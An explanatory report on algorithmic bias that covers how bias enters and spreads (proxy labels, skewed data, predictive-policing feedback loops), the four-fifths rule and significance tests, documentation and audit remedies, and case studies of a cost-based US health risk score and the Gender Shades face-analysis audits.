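# Algorithmic bias at scale: whether documentation, impact assessments and continuous auditing reduce harm

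## How bias enters a system and spreads, and what the remedies are

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system's errors or outcomes differ systematically between groups of people and disadvantage some groups without good reason. Hospitals, employers, lenders, police forces and welfare offices use computer systems to score and sort people. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which engineers give a program a large set of past cases and the program fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome of a new case. The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict is called its label. The label might be whether a borrower repaid a loan or whether a patient came back to the hospital within a month.

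The main remedies are documents and audits. Documents describe how a dataset or model was made, or whom a planned system might hurt. Audits test how a system treats different groups, either once or continuously while the system is in use. Whether either remedy reduces harm depends partly on where the bias came from, because each document or audit covers only part of a system's life.

### Four ways in

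The usual diagnosis, "biased data", is too vague to act on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two hypothetical engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the gap shrinks. The other trains a model on human ratings of job candidates, and it rates women as less suitable. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the raters underrated women and the new data has the same bias.

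Bias can enter a system through a label that measures the wrong thing. Arrests are used to measure crime, and painkiller prescriptions to measure pain. One widely used US health score used the cost of a patient's care to measure need. A model can predict such a label almost perfectly and still be wrong about what its users care about, and testing it against the same label won't reveal the error.

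The smile detector's problem was that groups were missing from its data. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers have used to train many image models, drew about 45 percent of its pictures from the United States, 1 percent from China and 2.1 percent from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which a model trained on it was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe. Representative sampling may not fix this, because a group that makes up 5 percent of the population will also make up 5 percent of the sample, which may still give the model too few examples to learn from.

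Proxies are a third way for bias to enter a system. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected trait, such as race, without naming it. Suppose most Black residents of a city live in six of its forty postcodes, and a lender deletes race from its files but keeps the address. A model trained on those files can still treat most Black applicants differently, and it will if that improves its fit to the lender's records.

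Bias also enters through past decisions that were themselves biased. A model trained on a firm's hiring or promotion decisions learns the firm's biases along with its judgement. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* makes this point about performance reviews and salaries, which partly reflect how a workplace treated people as well as how well they worked. Accurate records don't remove this bias. In 2018, 5 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were women, and an image search for "CEO" that matched that figure would be accurate but would still reproduce past bias.

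Some bias arises later still, when engineers build a model or staff use it. Engineers may fit one model to patients whose disease takes different forms, or make modelling choices that widen existing gaps. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) notes that Suresh and Guttag added this last source in a later version of their framework. Staff may also use a finished model for a job it doesn't suit. *ECHO* (2025) describes a common pattern in which a tool meant to assist a person ends up making the decision alone.

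### How a model can confirm its own mistakes

Once in use, a model can influence the data that its owners later use to check it. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but by chance the police files hold 11 crimes for North and 10 for South. Each morning a model predicts more crime in the district with more crime on file, and the only patrol goes there. Wherever it goes, it finds and records one crime, and nobody records anything in the other district. After 100 days the files hold 111 crimes for North and 10 for South. Anyone who checked the predictions against the files would have found them right every day.

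Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that sending patrols in proportion to each district's record also fails, though it is a less crude rule than sending every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime. Their model represents the crime records as an urn of balls, with one colour per district. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching district, put the ball back and, if they discover a crime, add another of the same colour. When crime rates are equal, each district's share of the patrols eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. If both districts start with one ball, every split is equally likely. If North starts with 11 and the other district with 10, North's final share averages 52 percent, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The police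 never learn that the districts have equal crime rates, which they would have learned by choosing a district at random each day.

The problem is worse when patrols find crime at different rates in the two districts. If they find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100 percent over time.

Real police files also include crimes that residents report, which arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. These dampen the loop without removing it. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run share of patrols for a district as

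x = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

where λ is the district's true share of crime and κ is the total weight of reported crime divided by the weighted difference in discovered crime between the districts. Say the two rates are 10 and 30 percent and the police give reported and discovered crime equal weight. Then λ is 0.25, κ is 2, and x comes to about 0.18. A district with a quarter of the crime gets 18 percent of the patrols.

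Lum and Isaac had earlier simulated how PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police and others used, would handle drug crime in Oakland. In the simulation, it repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions drifted well away from the true rates. Hiring and lending have the same underlying problem, since employers and lenders never find out how the applicants they turned down would have done.

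### From one error to many

A biased model harms people wherever it is used, whereas a biased interviewer harms only the people they interview. Models are also easy to copy, so a vendor, the company that builds a system, may sell the same model to many deployers, the organisations that use it to make decisions about people. Gaps in a dataset may carry over into many models, as happened with ImageNet. A general-purpose model may also underlie dozens of products whose buyers don't know they share it. If a tool wrongly turns away one extra woman in every hundred, that is 100 women at an employer with 10,000 female applicants, and 100,000 across a market with ten million.

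Human bias varies more from one employer to another, though it is not necessarily mild. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) describes an experiment that sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications with randomly varied names to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The experiment found no significant average gap between men and women, but J-PAL's summary, *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, reports that firms differed considerably, with some preferring women and others men. A woman rejected by a firm that preferred men could therefore apply to one that preferred women. Black applicants had no such offsetting preference on average, but they could at least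 avoid the worst employers by applying elsewhere.

That escape is harder under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that a shared vendor links an applicant's results at otherwise unrelated employers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that universal adoption can leave everyone worse off even when the shared algorithm outperforms each alternative, because all the adopters then make the same errors.

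Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about firms sharing an algorithm is overblown. If 90 firms each fill one job from 100 candidates, ten people go without work however the firms choose. Sharing an algorithm also does not obviously raise any one person's risk of being left without a job. With three candidates and two firms, a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of the 6 possible orderings if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of 36 if they rank separately, which is a third in both cases.

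The argument depends on a fixed number of places, and Hedden and Raghavan grant that where everyone above a set score gets in, separate algorithms would admit more people. Loans and fraud flags often work that way, so their reasoning is less reassuring there. They also grant that if every available algorithm were known to be severely biased against some group or other, sharing one would guarantee that some group was shut out. Their best point is that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when one ranking drives every outcome, although somebody still has to look for it.

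### The remedies and who carries them out

A datasheet is a structured document on why and how a dataset was assembled, what it contains and what it should not be used for. A model card is a short document on a model's intended uses, training data, limits and measured performance, by group where possible. An impact assessment is a written analysis, usually made before a system is used, of whom the system could harm and what its owners will do about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats datasheets and model cards as the two standard forms of documentation, and traces the impact assessment to a 2018 proposal by Reisman and colleagues, who modelled it on environmental assessment.

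A simpler remedy is a log of individual decisions, which records what went into the system for each person, what came out and what the staff then did. Without a log, people who want to contest a result have little evidence to cite, and auditors have few records to count.

| Remedy | Who carries it out | What it observes |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | The people who built the dataset | Data collection, before there is a model |
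| Model card | The model's developer | The finished model on test data, at release |
| Impact assessment | Usually the deployer | The planned use, before it begins |
| Log of decisions | The deployer | Each decision, during use |
| Internal audit | Staff of the developer or deployer | Any stage, including design |
| Audit paid for by the audited party | An outside firm under contract | Whatever the contract opens up |
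| Independent outside audit | Researchers, journalists, civil society groups | Mostly the system in use, often without inside access |
| Continuous auditing | The deployer, the vendor or an outside monitor | The system in use, for as long as it runs |

A bias audit tests whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups. Writers often sort audits into first-, second- and third-party, but they define these terms differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes an auditor paid by the developer as second-party and reserves "third-party" for auditors with no contract at all. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a third-party auditor as an ostensibly independent body engaged for the job, and notes that the work of journalists and academics doesn't conventionally count as an audit. Asking who paid and what the auditor was able to examine is safer than relying on the labels.

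Two audits of hiring software described by Brookings differed in the auditors' access and independence. HireVue, which sells automated job assessments, hired the firm ORCAA. ORCAA read the company's documentation of a single assessment and talked to staff and outsiders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the result in a press release. Pymetrics, a vendor of game-based tests, gave researchers at Northeastern University its source code, data and documents. They examined seven models, some picked at random, without telling the company beforehand what they would do, and they kept the right to publish. Both companies paid for their audits, but the university researchers had other income and received their money as a grant before they had results. The funding arrangements seem the most likely explanation for the difference between the audits, though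 two cases can't prove it. Regulation doesn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that under the EU's Digital Services Act, the audited organisation is itself responsible for ensuring that its auditor is independent.

Outsiders without access can still put pressure on organisations by publishing what they find. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes their aim as forcing organisations to fix a system or face public scrutiny. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts an example from 2020, when Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture cropping often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter released the code and ran a contest to find biases in it.

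The results of any one-off test can go out of date. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how, after release, the mix of people changes, users adapt to the system, and somebody finds a new use for it. The resulting change in a model's accuracy or fairness is called drift. Continuous auditing, an idea that *AuditMAI* (2024) traces to finance, means repeated or permanent measurement of a system in use, with thresholds that trigger action. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) lists the working parts: chosen measures, alert levels, automatic logs, and named people who must respond to alerts. Without those people, the audit would still detect problems, but nobody would be responsible for acting on them.

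### Measuring a gap in selection

Bias audits of hiring tools mostly use two figures. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends or passes. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in their Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, and a smaller gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant. Under the guidelines, employers should also keep records of impact by race and sex.

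Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, use an example of two firms to show why the rule needs an exception for small numbers. One firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women; the other hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have an impact ratio of 0.20/0.30, or 0.67, and both fail the rule. But if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed for hiring too few men.

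A significance test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. One common version divides the gap in selection rates by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. For the larger firm, p is 0.25, the standard error is 0.061 and z is 1.63. Chance would produce such a gap about 10 percent of the time, so even this firm's gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. For the small firm, z is 0.52, and chance would produce the gap about 60 percent of the time. With so few people, a statistician would prefer Fisher's exact test, which courts also use and which leads to the same conclusion. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same rates, z is 5.2, and chance would produce the gap less than once in a million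 times. From here on, "adverse impact" means an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference.

A widely shared tool can also satisfy the four-fifths rule and still hurt many people. If a tool passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold. But 500 fewer women than men pass, and the difference is statistically significant (z is about 7). Selection rates are only one of several measures of fairness, and these measures can conflict, as Amsterdam found with a welfare-fraud model.

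The rule has never been law. US courts can find disparate impact without a ratio below 0.8, and such a ratio does not prove it on its own. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. If a plaintiff shows this, the employer can still win by proving that the practice is job-related and necessary, unless the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory alternative.

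Even the rule of thumb now has an uncertain future. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The department says that under the office's own reading, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, while claimants must prove that the practice caused the gap and name an equally effective alternative. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Employment lawyers argue in Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) that liability for disparate impact will outlast the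 guidelines.

### Five links between a finding and a benefit

A document or an audit helps nobody by existing. For it to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone actually carries it out.
2. It finds the problem.
3. Someone with power over the system sees the finding.
4. The system changes, or staff change how they use it.
5. Outcomes improve for the people whom it was harming.

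The chain is less reliable than it looks because every link must hold. If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time.

Documented cases show where the chain can break. ORCAA's review of HireVue was weak at the second link because nobody analysed the data that could have revealed skewed outcomes. Amazon reached the fourth link when it discovered that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. But the company didn't disclose the problem, and the public learned of it only when a Reuters reporter found out some years later. Until then, other firms with similar tools had no warning.

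Moving from the third link to the fourth requires pressure on the system's owner. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that accountability requires sanctions and a forum with insight into what the owner did. Financial auditing has professional standards and liability for negligent auditors, but Brookings found no equivalent for hiring algorithms.

The fifth link is easy to mistake for the fourth. A developer can close a gap and improve the impact ratio by levelling down, which means making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Compensation or a reopened decision is firmer evidence of the fifth link than an improved ratio. Outside audits showed that an algorithm at DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, had a discriminatory impact, and *Can AI be Auditable?* says these audits led to recourse for those affected.

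Each of the ten cases below is checked against these five links in order, ending with whether anyone measured what happened to the people concerned.

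## A health risk score that used cost as a measure of need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments with a primary care doctor. The help is expensive and places are limited, so hospitals buy software that gives every patient a risk score. They favour patients with the highest scores because they assume that those with the greatest needs will gain the most.

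*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one leading score underrated the needs of Black patients. The paper did not name the product, but MarketBeat's *Racial bias in health care software aids whites over blacks* (2019) reports that the vendor Optum acknowledged it as its own, and the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. That figure covers all such products, of which Impact Pro was typical. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

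At the large academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the programme automatically. For scores between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's primary care doctor received some background from the records and a prompt to consider enrolment. Scores below the 55th percentile triggered no prompt.

### How an accurate score came to be unfair

The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sick people generally cost more, insurers already hold exact figures, and the programme aimed partly to save money.

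A patient's costs depend on both how ill they are and how much care they get. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on its white patients and $1,600 on its Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give these two the same score. It will rank a Black patient with four illnesses, who costs $6,400, below a white patient who is just as ill.

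In the hospital's records, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty keeps some patients from getting to a doctor, and that distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices also contribute. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

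### What the researchers measured

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the risk scores, the claims data used to calculate them and the patients' medical records. Outside auditors rarely get this much data. The researchers got it through a customer of the vendor and had no contact with the vendor until they had finished their analysis.

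Their main test asked whether patients with the same score had the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. A score that meets this condition is calibrated across the two groups. Whether a given score meets it depends on which outcome is used as Y.

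The score passed the test for bias when the outcome was cost, because Black and white patients with similar scores had similar later costs. Among patients with scores near the middle, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. Among those in the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had worse laboratory results and higher blood pressure. Using other studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 percent difference in death rates, though they did not observe deaths.

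To see how this affected places in the programme, they simulated a correction. Starting at the threshold, they replaced healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No working model achieved the 46.5 percent that people often quote. The simulation sorted patients by their recorded illnesses, whereas a real score has to predict them.

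The researchers also trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They tested each on patients it had not seen:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
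| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the score from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. However, that group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, which matters if the programme exists mainly to save money. For a hospital with that aim, scoring patients on avoidable cost looks like a sensible compromise, since these programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies.

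Optum then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction. They kept the same training process and the same input variables, which excluded race.

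### Why an ordinary audit would have passed it

An auditor who compared the score's predictions with patients' actual costs would have found them about equally accurate for Black and white patients. UnitedHealth Group, which owns Optum, defended the product on this ground, saying in a statement in the Star Tribune that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true but did not answer the criticism of using cost as a measure of need.

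An audit of selection rates would also have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, white patients would have appeared to be the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of about 0.63. Comparing selection rates does not account for differences in health, and Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients.

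Doctors did not correct the score much either. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the group 18.3 percent Black, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors undid a small part of the bias, but by the paper's test, the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be due to chance.

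Documentation could have exposed the choice of label if it had recorded both what the score should predict and what it did predict. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) recommends writing down both for every algorithm an organisation uses. It calls what the algorithm should predict, given the decision it informs, the "ideal target", and the variable it does predict the "actual target". For this score, they would be "health needs" and "total costs of care". The next step is to ask whether the difference between them is likely to be larger for some groups. Anyone who knew the research could have answered that, because studies had shown for at least two decades that hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs.

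The vendor had not hidden that the score predicted cost. In the *Playbook*'s illustration, a hospital manager describes the software as a "risk engine", and a colleague has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that it predicts cost. A model card that reported accuracy by race might have made matters worse, because it would have shown that the score predicted cost equally well for both groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) does include the relevant question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

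A written assessment can raise the suspicion of bias, but measuring the bias requires someone to compare the scores with health records, group by group. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* points out that this doesn't require opening up the model, so a vendor can't reasonably object that it would reveal trade secrets. Health records are also biased. A patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on file, so a count of chronic conditions probably understates illness among people who get less care. The researchers therefore also looked at blood tests and blood pressure, although those too exist only for patients who come in for care.

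### The same problem in hiring

The hospital's records contained a better measure of need than cost. Employers seldom have an equivalent, since they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using data from an audit study, which tests people's decisions rather than software. Like the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, the audit study used fictitious applications.

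In an experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. Employers called back the middle group 18 percent less often than the youngest, and the oldest group 35 percent less often. The résumés were comparable except for age, so the callback rates would have been equal without age discrimination.

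Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups and trained models to imitate the employers' decisions. They then tried a common remedy, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data at random until both age groups had the same callback rate. They judged the result by the false positive rate, which is the share of employer-rejected applicants whom the model would have called back. They subtracted the older group's rate from the younger group's, so a positive number means the model favours the younger group.

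This measure treats the employers' decisions as correct, and the paper gives a made-up example of how that can mislead. Employers reject 100 young and 100 older applicants, and a model would call back 30 of the young and 20 of the older ones. Those callbacks count as mistakes, so the gap in error rates is 10 percentage points. Now suppose that 20 other young applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that the model had also picked 15 of them. Counting these 20 as rejections raises the young group's error rate to 45 out of 120, or 37.5 percent. Suppose too that 20 of the rejected older applicants deserved callbacks, including 15 whom the model had picked. Removing these 20 from the rejections lowers the older group's error rate to 5 out of 80, or about 6 percent. The gap is now 31 points, although the model has not changed.

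With the real data, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much being young had raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to choose which decisions to reverse, and reversed decisions until the two age groups had equal callback rates. After the common remedy, a random forest model seemed to favour older applicants by 3.1 points when judged by the employers' original decisions, but it favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points when judged by the corrected ones. For a neural network, the gap measured against the corrected decisions was 9.5 points, which the paper's abstract reports as a disparity of about 10 percent. Training the random forest on corrected decisions, as well as judging it by them, cut its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points.

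The exact sizes are less certain than the main finding. The models predicted callbacks poorly. Given one applicant whom employers had called and one whom they had rejected, the models ranked the pair correctly less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The corrections are estimates, because nobody knows which individual decisions were discriminatory. The published procedure also reverses the rejections of the older applicants for whom age seemed to matter least, although by the paper's reasoning it should reverse the rejections of those for whom age mattered most. But the experiment establishes that callback rates should have been equal, and an auditor who trusts the original decisions can get even the direction of the bias wrong.

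### What happened afterwards

The audit of the health score had the first three of the five links: researchers carried it out, they found the problem, and the vendor saw and confirmed the result. New York's financial regulator and health commissioner also saw the result, and on 25 October 2019 they told UnitedHealth in a letter to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to MarketBeat, Optum called the findings "misleading", arguing that hospitals could and should add their own social and economic data to the cost score.

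That defence assumes hospitals knew they needed to. In *How software infuses racism into U.S. health care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross (2020) found that none of the developers of the most widely used products warned customers about racial disparities. At least half a dozen other common products predicted cost in much the same way. In one case Ross examined, a white patient's score was four times that of a Black patient with very similar health problems.

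It is harder to establish whether the fourth link held. The 84 percent reduction came from a trial version, and the 2019 paper describes releasing an improved score as a goal for a future round of development. A year later, Ross still described Optum's product as predicting cost. Some organisations did rethink their labels. The *Playbook* describes work with insurers and hospitals, including one organisation that wanted to help people with diabetes control their blood sugar. It trained a model only on patients who had taken the relevant blood test, used the model to find untested people at high risk, and planned to post them home testing kits. In early results, the people identified were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

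The wider industry seems to have changed less. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report that programmes for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people with low incomes, still typically choose patients by predicted cost or predicted hospital use. New York's financial regulator told insurers in 2024 to test their AI for bias, but the rules described in Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* cover underwriting and pricing, not how hospitals pick patients for extra help.

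On the fifth link, no published study appears to have followed patients after a hospital switched from predicting cost to predicting need. Members of the original team, writing for Brookings, call the harm to patients "unmeasured". The benefit of a fairer score is also uncertain because it depends on whether the extra help works. Some randomised trials of these programmes found large falls in emergency visits and hospital stays, but others, including a trial of the Camden Coalition's programme, found little or no effect.

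The closest evidence comes from Sheth and colleagues, who studied a different change of target among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State. All the clinics began by ranking patients by their predicted chance of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024 one group of clinics switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that chance. The clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits and stays per 1,000 member-months (one member-month is one patient enrolled for one month) than those that kept the old ranking. The effect was similar across racial groups.

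That is a measured change in patients' lives, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The clinics switched when they were ready, not by random assignment. Several authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and earns its money from reductions in hospital use. Only 31 percent of the patients took up the services, and the reported fall among them, 208 per 1,000 member-months, would account for only about 64 of the 92, so something else may also have differed between the two groups of clinics. Both rankings covered only the 30 percent of patients whom the original risk score had placed highest, so patients whom that score had wrongly placed below the cutoff were still left out.

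## Face analysis software: a public audit and what companies did next

Researchers could audit the health score only because one of the vendor's customers let them see its records. Face analysis software is easier to test from outside because several companies sell it as an online service. A developer sends in a photograph, and the service returns a guess about the person's age or sex. Anyone with an account can send in photographs of people whose age or sex they already know and count the mistakes.

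The best-known audit of face analysis software is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). In spring 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three services that classify faces as male or female. The sellers were Microsoft (Gebru's employer), IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

### How the usual test pictures hid the gap

Developers usually measure such software on a benchmark, a shared set of test pictures with known answers. The standard benchmark for face recognition was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. The developers of one system reported 97.35 percent accuracy on it, with no breakdown by race or sex. The benchmark was unbalanced partly because researchers often gathered pictures by using face-detection software to find faces online, which left out the kinds of faces that the software tended to miss.

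The US government had tried to create a better benchmark, called IJB-A, by aiming for geographic diversity and not using a face detector to build it. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled its 500 people by skin type and found that 59.4 percent were lighter-skinned men and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. Those 22 women were too few to measure an error rate precisely.

They therefore built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had high shares of women and their populations had mostly dark or mostly light skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale. The researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of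 the benchmark.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A service's overall error rate is the average of its group error rates, weighted by each group's share of the test pictures. For IBM on the parliamentarians, that is

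0.213 × 34.7 + 0.250 × 12.0 + 0.233 × 7.1 + 0.303 × 0.3 ≈ 12.1 percent

With the same group error rates and IJB-A's mix of people, the answer would be

0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 percent

The software would look more than twice as good without having changed. Balancing the benchmark isn't enough, because IBM's overall error rate of 12.1 percent doesn't show that its service misclassified one in three darker-skinned women. Separate figures for men and women, or for lighter and darker skin, would also have understated the problem. Face++, for example, was more accurate on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so a single figure for darker skin would have hidden some of its errors on darker-skinned women.

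The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were of good and consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. On these, Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women. Skin tone may not be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that were rare in the companies' training data.

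None of the companies' documentation reported accuracy on any existing benchmark for guessing a person's sex. Model cards, which some of the same researchers proposed around that time, are supposed to fill this kind of gap.

### What the companies did next

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent their results to the three companies, with the company names removed. This followed a practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw give the maker time to fix it before they publish. The *New York Times* published the names in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the notice, just before the researchers presented their paper at a conference. Microsoft and Face++ took about six months.

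In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji ran the test again. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) compares the new versions of the products with the old ones and with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
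| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had narrowed the gap without worsening results for lighter-skinned men, whose faces the software misclassified at rates close to zero in both 2017 and the later test. The results show that the gap could be fixed within months.

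These results don't prove that the audit caused the change. To estimate the effect of being named, one would subtract the improvement at the unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, from the improvement at the named ones, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If neither did worse that year than random guessing, which would get half of all faces wrong, Amazon cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at most 37 percent and Kairos by at most 55 percent. Microsoft cut its rate by 93 percent, Face++ by 88 percent and IBM by 51 percent. So Microsoft and Face++ very probably improved more than the unnamed companies, but IBM may not have.

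Even a larger improvement could have other causes. The researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, and the named companies may have been planning new versions anyway. Kairos is also a poor comparison, since its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and errors fell most for the group the audit had highlighted, so the audit probably at least sped up the fixes.

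After its fix, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but Buolamwini and Raji found a rate of 17 percent. IBM counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence, while the researchers counted every answer.

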